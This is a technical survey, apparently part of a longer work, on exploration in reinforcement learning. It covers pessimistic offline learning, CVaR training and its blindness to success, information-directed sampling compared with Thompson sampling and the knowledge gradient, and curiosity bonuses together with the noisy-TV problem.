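An offline learner can mistake luck for a good treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients received treatment A and 600 recovered. Twenty other treatments each have only two patients on record, and each works 40 percent of the time. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the twenty has a record in which both patients recovered. A greedy learner would then recommend that treatment to everyone. A few failures would usually expose the mistake if the learner could keep observing patients, but offline it has only the existing records.

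A pessimistic learner subtracts from each estimate a margin that shrinks with the amount of data. With a margin of one over the square root of the number of patients, treatment A scores 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57 and the treatment with the perfect record scores 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, so the learner recommends A.

A simple general argument explains this. Let u(a) be the margin for option a, and suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth. The pessimist picks the option with the highest lower bound. That option's true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most 2u(best) below its true value, so the pessimist loses at most 2u(best), however little is known about the other options. It therefore needs good data on only one good option. A greedy learner's loss is limited only to u(best) + u(chosen), and the chosen option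 may have hardly any data, so the greedy learner needs enough data on every option to rule out a large overestimate.

*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, describes two ways to make a learner pessimistic. The learner can subtract a term for uncertainty from its value estimates, or it can use a lower bound on the values. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) does the second by adding a penalty during training that keeps the estimates low. The tutorial notes that taking the minimum of two critics, a pessimistic method, is also popular for agents that can explore. Its explanation is that overestimation may be harmless or even useful for exploration but can make the networks' parameters explode and leave the networks less able to learn.

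The same margin becomes harmful once the learner can collect new data. Suppose one of the twenty rare treatments really works 90 percent of the time. Its score can't exceed 0.29, so the pessimistic learner passes it over. An offline learner has to accept this loss because it can't test the treatment. But if the learner starts treating patients and keeps the same rule, it will keep giving everyone treatment A, although a small trial would soon reveal the better one.

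### Training on the worst episodes

Risk-averse agents respond to chance. The most common measure they use is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a level α, it is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes:

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α]

where R is the return and q_α is the value below which a share α of returns lies. At α = 0.05, the agent cares only about how well it does in the worst 5 percent of episodes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

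Maximising CVaR is equivalent to solving a worst-case problem, which is one reason people confuse risk aversion with pessimism. A 5 percent CVaR is the lowest average an adversary could produce if it could make any outcome up to 20 times as likely as it really is. But that limit of 20 stays fixed however much the agent learns, while a pessimistic agent's set of plausible models shrinks towards the true one.

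*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a failure specific to training for CVaR, using a small environment called the Guarded Maze. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32 points, and gets 16 for reaching a target. A short path leads through a zone that has a guard in 20 percent of episodes. The guard takes a number of points that averages 32 and varies widely. A longer path avoids the zone.

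An agent that crosses the zone loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average, and the short path has the best average return. In the worst 5 percent of crossings, however, the loss averages about 76 points. An agent that maximises CVaR at this level should take the long path.

The standard training method runs a batch of 400 episodes, keeps the 20 with the lowest returns and discards the rest. It then changes the policy to improve on those 20. In the maze, the lowest returns come from meeting a guard who imposes a large penalty or from never reaching the target. During training the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5 percent, so the method discarded every example of the behaviour it was meant to find. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

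The method often learned nothing even from the episodes it kept. It weights each episode by the difference between that episode's return and the cutoff q_α. In most training steps, the agent had wandered around in all the worst episodes without reaching the target or the guard, and each of these episodes had a return of −32. The cutoff was then also −32, so every difference was zero and the policy didn't change.

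Greenberg and colleagues prove that such a plateau is very hard to leave. Suppose the worst share β of a policy's returns are all equal, with β now standing for a share of episodes and larger than α. With batches of N episodes, the probability of escaping blindness within n training steps is at most

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and a million steps, this probability is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because they reduce chance errors in the estimated cutoff.

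Blindness to success resembles turn-off in that the agent settles into poor behaviour and stays there. But this agent's choices still produce data. It takes the long path repeatedly, and the learning rule discards the results. More exploration alone would therefore change little, as long as successful episodes stay out of the worst 5 percent.

The proposed remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first starts training with α = 1, so that every episode counts, and gradually lowers α to the target level over the first 80 percent of training. By itself, this led the agent to the short path, which has the better average return over all episodes. The second part runs more episodes under bad conditions, such as more frequent guards that impose larger penalties, and corrects for this when calculating the update. By itself, this left the agent still unable to learn from its successes. With both parts, the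 agent learned from its successes and from how often the short path went wrong, and it chose the long path.

CeSoR also worked in a simulated driving task, where the agent follows an erratic car that rarely but suddenly brakes hard. At α = 0.01, it reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 percent. The standard CVaR method did worse there than an agent that ignored risk, even when judged by CVaR. In a third task, which involved allocating computer servers, the standard method kept eight running at all times, while CeSoR's agent kept five and added more at peak loads. CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which is often unavailable outside a simulator.

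### Optimistic about the unknown, averse to chance

A risk-averse agent can also fail because it doesn't gather the data in the first place. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a limit. In its version of the Guarded Maze, the short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, the long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a guard in 15 percent of episodes, the short path's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit, but its cost in the worst 5 percent of episodes is 20, which is above it.

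An existing risk-averse algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), often ended up taking neither path. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that it overestimated the cost of the long path and so explored it too little. Their method, ORAC, trains several critics for the reward and several for the cost. Where the critics disagree, it chooses actions during training using a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the cost. The cost estimate is still a CVaR, so ORAC isn't optimistic about a path whose costs are variable but well known. The policy being learned is trained as before.

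| Probability of a guard | Algorithm | Runs that learned the long path | Average training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

Each row covers ten runs, and a run counts as 500,000 steps if the agent never learned the long path. McCarthy and colleagues helped both algorithms by adding a small bonus in one corner of the maze, because agents in early experiments didn't explore the long path enough.

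ORAC's advantage was smaller in other tasks. In a robot navigation task at a 25 percent CVaR level, its reward was 32.8 against 32.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. In a simulation of a building's energy use, it earned more reward than WCSAC but had a slightly higher constraint cost, and both agents stayed within the limit.

The maze result shows why it is useful to distinguish ignorance from chance. An agent can be optimistic about an unfamiliar path and still refuse a familiar one that occasionally ends very badly. The unfamiliar path may turn out to be the dangerous one, however. ORAC aims for a policy that is safe after training and doesn't guarantee safety during training.

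### When attention to bad episodes widens exploration

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict all this, because giving extra weight to bad episodes made its agents explore more. The agents were simulated robots trained to reach goals, press buttons and push objects while avoiding obstacles. In five of six environments, this "pessimistic" weighting produced a higher total reward and fewer collisions and other penalties than two standard algorithms. A milder version did so in the sixth.

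In their explanation, this kind of training makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. The robots' actions vary randomly around a preferred value, and about 68 percent of them fall within one standard deviation of it. The update narrows the variation when one of these actions turns out well and widens it when one turns out badly. Bad episodes contain more actions that turned out badly, so giving those episodes extra weight keeps the policy more varied and makes it less likely to settle too early.

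The weighting is also much gentler than CVaR's. The table compares an episode's weight in each objective, relative to a weight of 1 in ordinary training.

| Rank of the episode's return | CVaR at 5 percent | Weighting of Markowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd percentile (very bad) | 20 | 2.5 |
| Median | 0 | 0.9 |
| 98th percentile (very good) | 0 | 0.3 |

A successful episode still counts for something here. The kind of pessimism differs too. Taking the minimum of two critics lowers the scores of actions the agent knows little about, and the 80% pessimist does the same with whole options. The weighting of Markowitz and colleagues applies only to episodes that have already happened, so it pushes the agent away from behaviour it has tried and found bad but doesn't penalize what it hasn't tried.

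The training is also on-policy, meaning each update uses fresh episodes from the current policy, so a more varied policy immediately produces more varied data. Wider exploration probably explains only part of the improvement. Markowitz and colleagues note that another algorithm they tested had even more varied policies and still earned less. They suggest that constant attention to the worst outcomes also helps directly, because once the agent has fixed one weakness, the next one moves to the bottom of the ranking and gets the extra weight.

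## Information-directed sampling and the price of information

Pessimistic agents avoid actions whose outcomes are uncertain. A designer can instead give each action credit for the information it will yield, which requires choosing a unit of information and deciding how much reward each unit is worth. These choices can greatly change how the agent behaves, and an agent that follows one well-known rule for valuing information never tries the uncertain option.

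### How much one try reveals

The usual unit comes from information theory. The entropy of a belief measures how uncertain it is:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over all possibilities x. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all possibilities are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the safe-or-uncertain choice, the uncertain option is better with probability 0.2, so the agent's belief about which option is best has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The maximum for two possibilities is 0.69 nats.

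One success raises the belief to 3/7 and the entropy to 0.68, so the agent is less sure than before. One failure lowers the belief to 1/13 and the entropy to 0.27. A success has probability 0.35, so the entropy after one try averages 0.415 nats, 0.085 less than before. This expected reduction is the information gain of the uncertain option. It is also the mutual information between the best action and the result of the try, so learning which option is best would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the result by the same amount. The safe option has an information gain of zero.

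### Regret squared per nat

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that weighs this gain against regret. Let Δ(a) be the expected regret of taking action a once, and g(a) its information gain about which action is best. The agent picks a probability for each action, written together as π, and Δ(π) and g(π) are the resulting averages. It chooses the π that minimises the information ratio:

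Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

In the safe-or-uncertain choice, an agent that knew which option was better would earn 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55 a round. The safe option therefore has an expected regret of 0.05 and the uncertain one 0.20. If the agent takes the uncertain option with probability q, the ratio is

(0.05 + 0.15q)² / 0.085q

This is infinite at q = 0 and 0.47 at q = 1. It is lowest, at 0.35, when q = 1/3, so the agent tries the uncertain option a third of the time.

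At that point its expected regret is 0.10, twice that of the safe option. In any choice between two options where the better-looking one reveals nothing, the rule raises the probability of exploring until the expected regret has doubled or it is always exploring. An agent that would lose little by staying ignorant therefore accepts little extra regret to learn more. Thompson sampling has no such limit. In Leike's bandit with a hundred unknown options, it lost about 50, whereas information-directed sampling would lose only about 1.

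How often the agent tries the uncertain option depends on its belief about that option. After one success, it takes the option every time. After one failure, it tries again about once in 11 rounds. After two failures, the Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.99 stops trying, but this agent still tries about once in 35 rounds. Its expected regret over a thousand rounds is about 4, compared with 50 for the greedy agent.

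### Why the rule squares regret and randomises

If two options differ by a small amount δ, telling them apart from noisy rewards takes on the order of 1/δ² tries, so each try yields information of order δ². Regret divided by information would then be of order 1/δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks, but squared regret divided by information stays bounded, which is enough for a guarantee.

In every round, regret equals √(Ψg). The information gains of all rounds together can't exceed the entropy H that the agent starts with, because entropy never falls below zero. A fixed total of information produces the largest sum of square roots when it is spread evenly over the T rounds. If Ψ never exceeds some number C, it follows that

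expected regret ≤ √(CHT)

Russo and Van Roy show that C is at most half the number of options. For the safe-or-uncertain choice, this gives a bound of 22 over a thousand rounds. The bound is loose, but per round it shrinks to zero as T grows, which rules out a steady loss like the greedy agent's. If rewards depend linearly on d features, C is at most d/2, however many options there are. If the agent sees the reward every option would have given, C is at most 1/2.

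Squaring the regret also makes the agent randomise. Without the square, the ratio in the example would be lowest at q = 1 whatever the agent believed, and the agent would keep taking a bad option no matter how often it failed.

Russo and Van Roy use the safe-or-uncertain choice to show that a rule based only on the current belief needs some randomness. A deterministic rule that picks the safe option at some belief will pick it forever. If the rule picks the uncertain option at every belief, the agent keeps taking it even when it is bad. Either way, there is a starting belief from which expected regret grows by a fixed amount each round. The discounted Bayes-optimal agent follows a deterministic rule based only on its current belief, which is why it can abandon a good option forever.

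The agent never needs to mix more than two actions, however many it has. Each action is a point on a chart of regret against information, and mixing actions gives the points between them. The best mixture lies on an edge of the resulting polygon, and any point on an edge can be reached by mixing the two actions at its ends. A computer can therefore find the best mixture by checking pairs of actions.

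### One observation at a time

The knowledge gradient, an older rule, seems more sensible at first. It values an observation by how much the next decision is expected to improve. Let V be the expected reward of the action that currently looks best. The knowledge gradient of an action is the expected increase in V after one observation of that action. The agent multiplies this by the number of rounds left, adds the action's own expected reward and picks the action with the highest total.

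In the safe-or-uncertain choice, a single success isn't enough to put the uncertain option ahead, so V stays at 0.5 whatever the result, and the knowledge gradient is zero. Multiplying it by the number of remaining rounds still gives zero, so the agent takes the safe option forever, as the greedy agent does. Russo and Van Roy point out that this happens for every starting belief up to 1/4.

So a method built to value information can stall as completely as a controller that has turned off, but for different reasons. It stalls because its estimate is low, as with the greedy agent, and because it looks only one observation ahead.

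The two-step lookahead in the control example was just as short, but it did produce probing because a slightly better estimate of b always allowed a slightly better second input. Even a little information therefore had some value. With two separate options, a change in belief has value at the next decision only if the belief crosses 1/2. Information-directed sampling avoids this problem because it uses entropy, which accounts for a change in belief whether or not it alters the next choice. The lookahead's advantage is that it values information directly in units of cost, whereas a nat has no fixed value.

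Russo and Van Roy compared the rules on simulated problems with ten options that give a reward of 1 or 0, over 1,000 rounds. Information-directed sampling had an average regret of 18.0, Thompson sampling 28.1 and the knowledge gradient 51.0. The knowledge gradient's regret also varied widely between runs. It was below 0.7 in the best tenth, because the rule happened to settle on the best option at once, and above 159 in the worst tenth.

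A modified version called KG\*, which evaluates trying the same option many times in a row, scored 18.4. It still fails when the agent has to combine different experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 ingredients works, a mixture pays the fraction of it made up of that ingredient, and an outside option always pays 1/2. Testing a mixture of half the ingredients would halve the list of candidates, but it couldn't by itself beat the outside option. Both versions of the knowledge gradient therefore give such a test no value and check single ingredients, which takes about 500 tests on average. Information-directed sampling halves the list each time and needs ten tests.

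The knowledge gradient does have the advantage of accounting for the time left. In a problem with normally distributed rewards, its regret over ten rounds was 9.2, against 9.8 for a version of information-directed sampling. Over 2,000 rounds its regret was higher, at 80.0 against 68.4. In the safe-or-uncertain choice, information-directed sampling would try the uncertain option a third of the time even in the last round, when information is worthless. Russo and Van Roy expect the rule could be adapted to known horizons and discounting, but they don't do this.

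### Actions that are never the best

Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound algorithms take only actions that might be the best. They therefore never take an action that the agent knows is suboptimal, however much it would reveal.

Suppose one of a hundred numbered options always gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra option gives 1/(2n), where n is the number of the best option. This reward is never more than 1/2, so the extra option is never the best choice, but it reveals n. Information-directed sampling takes the extra option once, loses about 0.97 on average, and chooses the best option from then on. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds test the hundred options one by one and lose about 50 on average. Even a greedy agent does better than these two, because it tries the extra option first, which has an expected reward of 0.026 compared with 0.01 for each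 of the others.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more natural example. A mail robot has a package for someone in an unfamiliar building. With Thompson sampling, it tries one office after another. It never visits the building directory, because no ideal delivery route includes that stop.

The same blind spot can affect an online shop that shows ten products at a time to a customer whose type, one of a hundred, is unknown. If the shop knew the type, it would show ten products of that type, so Thompson sampling always shows ten of one type and may need close to a hundred rounds to find the right one. Russo and Van Roy show that their rule offers ten different types at once, and finds the right one within about ten rounds if customers reliably pick a product of their own type when they see one.

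### Paying for information the agent can't use

A simpler way to value information is to add it to the reward. The agent maximises expected reward + λ × information gain, where λ is the fixed amount of reward that one nat of information is worth. The curiosity bonuses common in deep reinforcement learning have a similar form.

In the safe-or-uncertain choice, this agent tries the uncertain option if 0.35 + 0.085λ exceeds 0.5, which requires λ above about 1.8. As failures accumulate, the information gained from another try shrinks towards zero, while the reward given up rises towards 0.25. Any fixed λ therefore eventually becomes too low, and the agent stops trying the uncertain option for good. With λ = 10, it stops when failures outnumber successes by two.

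| Rule | Chance of trying the uncertain option at a belief of 0.2 | At a belief of 1/37 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Bayes-optimal, discount factor 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward plus 10 × information | 1 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 1/5 | 1/37 |
| Information-directed sampling | 1/3 | 1/35 |

Russo and Van Roy also offer an additive version of their rule, which minimises Δ(π)² − λg(π). Because this version squares regret, a very small chance of exploring adds very little to the first term. In this example, any λ above about 0.23 keeps the agent exploring at every belief.

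What the agent learns about matters as much as how much reward it gives up to learn it. Designers often reward information about the whole environment, because it is easier to compute than information about the best action. Russo and Van Roy use another shop to show the danger of this. The shop has 100 products and can show a customer as many as it likes. The customer picks a favourite among those on display, and the shop earns 1 if that is the customer's top product overall, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. The shop doesn't know the ranking but doesn't need to, because showing all 100 products always earns 1.

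An agent that values information about the ranking starts by showing everything, which reveals the favourite. Showing everything again would teach it nothing. If it leaves out the favourite, it earns only 1/2 but gains 4.6 nats of information by learning which product comes second. With any λ above about 0.11, leaving out the favourite scores higher than showing everything again. The agent may then continue down the ranking, hiding what the customer wants in order to learn facts that will never change its decision.

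The entropy is about 364 nats for the full ranking and zero for the best action. Information-directed sampling counts only information about the best action, so it shows everything in every round.

### Information that leads to information

Information-directed sampling is also short-sighted, since it counts only what the next observation will reveal about the best action. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025; a different Russo) tests this weakness in a variant that ignores regret and always takes the action with the largest information gain. The variant is meant only to identify the best action in few tries.

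In one of their examples, the agent knows that option 1 pays zero on average, but if it takes option 1 exactly twice, that option's reward from then on encodes the identity of the best option. The first try reveals nothing, so the information-maximising agent never takes option 1. It therefore needs a number of tries proportional to the number of options to find the best one, although a few would be enough.

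This counterexample concerns the variant, but minimising the ratio wouldn't help. Option 1 has the highest expected regret and gives no immediate information, so including it could only increase the ratio. The counterexample doesn't contradict the regret bound, which assumes that taking an option doesn't change its reward distribution.

A second example has no such change. Option 1 reveals which other option holds a clue, and that clue identifies the best option. With ten options, taking option 1 first has an information gain of only 0.12 nats, because it directly rules out only the option with the clue as the best one. An untested option has a gain of at least 0.23 nats, since it might hold the clue. The agent therefore searches at random for the clue, even though option 1 would have revealed where it is. Russo and colleagues prove that with seven or more options this is not the fastest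 strategy if the agent must be sufficiently sure of its final answer.

They also trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose whole sequences of tests. In simulations with chains of one to nine such clues, it identified the best option in fewer tries than the information-maximising rule. Both methods used the same trained network to interpret the results, so the difference came from how they chose what to test. But the learned strategy had trained on many problems of the same kind.

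Delayed information is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent may have to walk down a long corridor before it can read a sign. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) extends the regret analysis to agents that act without restarts and without seeing the environment's full state. It treats information as a means to reward and examines which information an agent should seek and which it should keep. According to Liu and colleagues, information-directed agents in such settings need some way to value what they can learn only after several steps that sacrifice reward. Computing the ratio exactly is also usually too hard, so practical versions minimise an upper bound on it. So far, researchers have run them only on bandits and fairly small environments.

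### Without a trusted prior

The ratio depends on the agent's belief, so if the prior is badly wrong, both the expected regret and the information gain are wrong. The guarantee holds only on average over problems drawn from that prior.

Neu, Papini and Schwartz (2024), in *Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling*, remove this dependence for contextual bandits. They replace Bayes' rule with an update that favours models in which the agent could do well:

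new weight ∝ old weight × (likelihood of the result)^η × e^(−λ × lowest achievable loss)

Here η is a constant and λ is small, on the order of 1/√T in the worst case. The agent then minimises a ratio that it computes from these optimistic weights. The regret bound holds for every model on the agent's list, not just on average, but the true model must be on the list.

In the safe-or-uncertain choice, the extra factor makes the agent more optimistic about the uncertain option even when it takes the safe one and learns nothing. If loss is 1 minus reward, the lowest achievable loss is 0.25 if the uncertain option is good and 0.5 if it is bad. For a thousand rounds, λ is about 0.03, so the factor raises the odds that the option is good by about 0.8 percent each round. After about 175 rounds of taking the safe option, the weight on "good" would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. This growing optimism leads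 a stalled agent to try the uncertain option, much as growing error led a cautious controller to start acting again.

Neu and colleagues build partly on a worst-case theory that Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin published in 2021. In that theory, the agent has a reference model, its current best prediction of what each action will yield, and no prior belief. The decision-estimation coefficient of a policy is the largest value, over all models on the agent's list, of

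regret − γ × (distance from the reference model)²

The distance, called the Hellinger distance, measures how much a model's predictions for the chosen actions differ from those of the reference model. The policy can therefore score badly only under a model that its own data wouldn't distinguish from the reference model. The same failure to distinguish between models makes a decoy dangerous to a greedy agent. The agent picks the action probabilities that minimize this worst case.

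Suppose the uncertain option is bad under the reference model. A certainty-equivalent agent would never try it. With γ = 50, about the right size for a thousand rounds, an agent using the new rule tries it 3.5 percent of the time. If it tried the option less often, the worst case would become the one where the option is good, because the agent would lose reward without collecting enough data to notice.

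The theory gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any algorithm, and a simple algorithm that nearly matches it. With K actions and N models, the coefficient is at most K/γ, and the total error of the reference models can be kept to about log N. Regret is then at most KT/γ + γ log N, which is 2√(KT log N) for the best choice of γ.

Neu and colleagues object that the worst case covers every model on the list, including those the data have already made implausible. The algorithm therefore can't take full advantage of easy problems. Their own method averages over the optimistic weights instead, and it learns faster when the lowest achievable loss is small.

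### Language models that estimate regret and information

Computing information gain takes time even in simple problems. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, a decision among 70 options took about 0.19 seconds, several thousand times as long as with Thompson sampling. An approximation based on variance can help in some problems, and with ten options its regret was 18.1, almost the same as with the exact calculation. But for a task described in ordinary language, there may be no formula for the belief or the possible results.

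In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) had language models carry out the separate steps of a known algorithm. For Thompson sampling, one model keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, another writes a plausible hypothesis based on that summary, and a third acts as if the hypothesis were true. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, this agent had lower regret than three other designs for language-model agents.

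The language models were poor at drawing a hypothesis at random. In a bandit with five options, they often generated the hypothesis that favoured the most successful option so far, so the agent acted almost greedily. It explored more like true Thompson sampling only when Arumugam and Griffiths raised the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, above its usual value of 1.

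The information-directed version, as Liu and colleagues describe it, keeps the written summary but doesn't draw a hypothesis. Instead, one additional language model estimates the expected regret of each available action, and another estimates its immediate information gain. Ordinary code then finds the action probabilities that minimise the ratio and uses them to draw an action, so the randomness comes from the code and doesn't depend on a language model's temperature.

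In a version of Wordle with digits instead of letters, the Thompson-sampling agent was at a disadvantage because it only entered codes that could still be correct. The information-directed agent first tested all the digits it hadn't yet tried and then worked out their order, which was closer to the Bayes-optimal strategy.

Liu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single game. The method needs two estimates for every action at every step, which is manageable for ten digits but not for all the sentences an agent might write. The regret bound assumes exact values computed from a correct belief, so it doesn't apply to a language model's estimates. If the model estimates that a useful test has zero information gain and higher regret than some other action, the agent will never run that test.

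## Curiosity that is captured by noise

Calculating information gain is too slow for most agents that learn with neural networks, so researchers often give these agents a cheaper reason to explore. An intrinsic reward is a bonus that the agent calculates for itself when it sees something new, predicts something badly or learns something. The agent then maximises

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

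where β sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus can also replace the task reward entirely. Burda, Edwards and colleagues did this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Their agents learned to play many Atari video games from curiosity alone and got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game. The study's explanation is that game designers guide players from one new thing to the next, so in many games curiosity and progress happen to coincide.

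### Prediction error and the noisy TV

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors, since a large error may mean there is something to learn. But an error can also come from chance. More data can remove uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge (epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty), but not uncertainty that comes from chance (aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty).

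In the safe-or-uncertain choice, the agent's best prediction is 0.5 for the safe option and 0.35 for the uncertain one. If the result is 1 with probability m and the agent predicts m, the expected squared error is m(1 − m).

| | Safe option | Uncertain option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| Irreducible part | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Reducible part | 0 | 0.04 |

Even an agent that knew whether the uncertain option was good would have an error of 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875, so only the remaining 0.04 comes from not knowing this.

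An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore takes the safe option, a fair coin from which it can learn nothing. Since m(1 − m) is never above 0.25, no belief about the uncertain option could give that option a larger bonus than the coin's. Adding the bonus to the task reward widens the safe option's lead from 0.15 to 0.15 + 0.0225β.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static. Every frame is unpredictable, so the reward for curiosity never runs out. When Burda and colleagues put such a TV in a maze, their agents learned much more slowly, although some eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

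*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests this problem on a small scale, in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in one half has its own fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random picture on every visit. The agent trains a model to predict the pictures, and the score is the model's error on the fixed ones after 35,000 steps. Guessing grey for every pixel gives an error of 7.07. An agent that wandered at random reached 2.35. An agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the fixed pictures within a few thousand steps and ended at 7.11, no better than guessing grey.

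Better training would not solve the problem, because the fault lies in the reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies agents that maximise intrinsic rewards perfectly. In its example, a machine's alarm may ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either learn whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display stays off, or keep watching the display show random digits and colours with known probabilities. For every discount factor, an agent that maximises its prediction error chooses the display. If the alarm then stays silent, the agent can never be certain whether it will ring later or not at all.

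### Changing what the agent predicts

One remedy is to have the agent predict only the parts of its observations that matter. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues trained a network φ to turn each observation into a short list of features, from which a second network had to work out what action the agent had just taken. Features that the agent can't influence, such as leaves moving in the wind, don't help with this task, so φ tends to drop them. The bonus is the error in predicting the remaining features:

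intrinsic reward = ‖φ(next state) − predicted φ(next state)‖²

The feature map φ filters out noise from a TV that the agent can't control. If the agent can change the channel, the random pictures depend on its actions, so φ keeps them and the method fails. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a remote-controlled TV.

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues also introduced in 2018, replaces the prediction of what comes next with an artificial task. A network f with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce them:

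intrinsic reward = ‖f(next state) − f̂(next state)‖²

The same observation always produces the same numbers, so the task itself involves no chance. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. A coin soon becomes familiar because it has only two results, but static almost never repeats, so every frame is unfamiliar.

The method's results depend heavily on what the networks receive as input. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, this method ended with an error of 6.84 with the pictures as input and 2.22 with only the agent's position. The safe-or-uncertain choice has a similar problem. If the networks receive only the reward, 1 or 0, the coin makes both results familiar, so the uncertain option earns no bonus even though the agent has never tried it. If they also receive the option's name, trying it counts as new.

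*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested random network distillation, a curiosity method, in a maze with four rooms. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. In one room, off to the side, an extra coordinate takes a new random value at every step. The reward for reaching the goal had twice the weight of the curiosity bonus. Over 300,000 steps, the curious agent still spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent that explored only in pursuit of the goal, and it kept going back even after finding the goal. The noise had a smaller effect on task success. The curious agent's success rate, originally 90 percent, fell by about 11 percent, and the other agent's, originally 98 percent, fell by about 8 percent. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) likewise found that random network distillation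 gave its largest bonuses for watching a noisy TV. Of the curiosity methods it tested, only one with an added memory of past surprises did better than an agent with no bonus.

A more recent approach keeps only features that help to predict where the agent will be later. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, train two networks, φ and ψ, so that φ(state, action) is close to ψ(later state) when the later state tends to follow. The bonus is the distance between them:

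intrinsic reward = ‖φ(state, action) − ψ(later state)‖

The curiosity reward is large when the agent's future is hard to foresee. Static that changes at every step doesn't help predict later states, so the networks learn to ignore it. In a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy TV, the agent still covered every cell. Mohamed and colleagues ran no other method in this test and gave no task reward, so the result shows that the method resists noise, but not that it does better than other methods.

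Randomness in the agent's own path could still attract it. With perfect networks, the average bonus is highest when an action leads to the same mix of later states as the agent has seen overall. A trapdoor that dropped the agent at a random familiar place would produce that mix however often the agent used it.

### Separating ignorance from chance

A designer can also try to measure the reducible part of the error directly. In 2019 Pathak and colleagues trained several models on the same data and used their disagreement as the bonus:

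intrinsic reward = variance of the models' predictions

With enough data, all the models predict 1/2 for a fair coin, so their disagreement disappears even though each toss remains unpredictable. Suppose one of five models predicts that the uncertain option will succeed 3/4 of the time and the other four predict 1/4. The variance of their predictions is 0.04, which is exactly the reducible part of the error. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement to train a model of driving before the agent has any driving task.

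The drawbacks are that training several models takes more compute and that they may all make the same mistake. If a designer draws five models at random from the agent's belief, there is a 33 percent chance that all of them treat the uncertain option as bad. Their disagreement is then zero, so an agent that explores only for this bonus has no reason to try the option.

A single model is enough if it also estimates the noise. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues proposed this in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Their network predicts both the next state and the variance of the result, and the bonus is

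intrinsic reward = squared prediction error − λ × predicted variance

With λ = 1 and correct variances, the agent earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 on average from the coin and 0.2275 − 0.1875 = 0.04 from the uncertain option. But the network must learn the variances from data, and until it does, noise can still attract the agent.

Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, trains a separate network to predict how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can, and subtracts that prediction from the current error. The estimate for the random pictures was within 5 percent of the correct value after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the fixed pictures. The final error was 1.86, the lowest of the methods tested, compared with 1.74 for an agent that was told the exact noise level.

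Bhaskara and Wang point out that an underestimate of the noise tends to correct itself, because the bonus stays high and the agent returns and collects data that raise the estimate. An overestimate can last. Suppose the agent estimates the uncertain option's noise at 0.23 when the true value is 0.1875. The option's bonus is then slightly negative and the coin's is zero, so the agent never collects the data that would lower the estimate. Data from similar situations might correct it, but otherwise the result is lock-in caused by a mistaken model of the noise.

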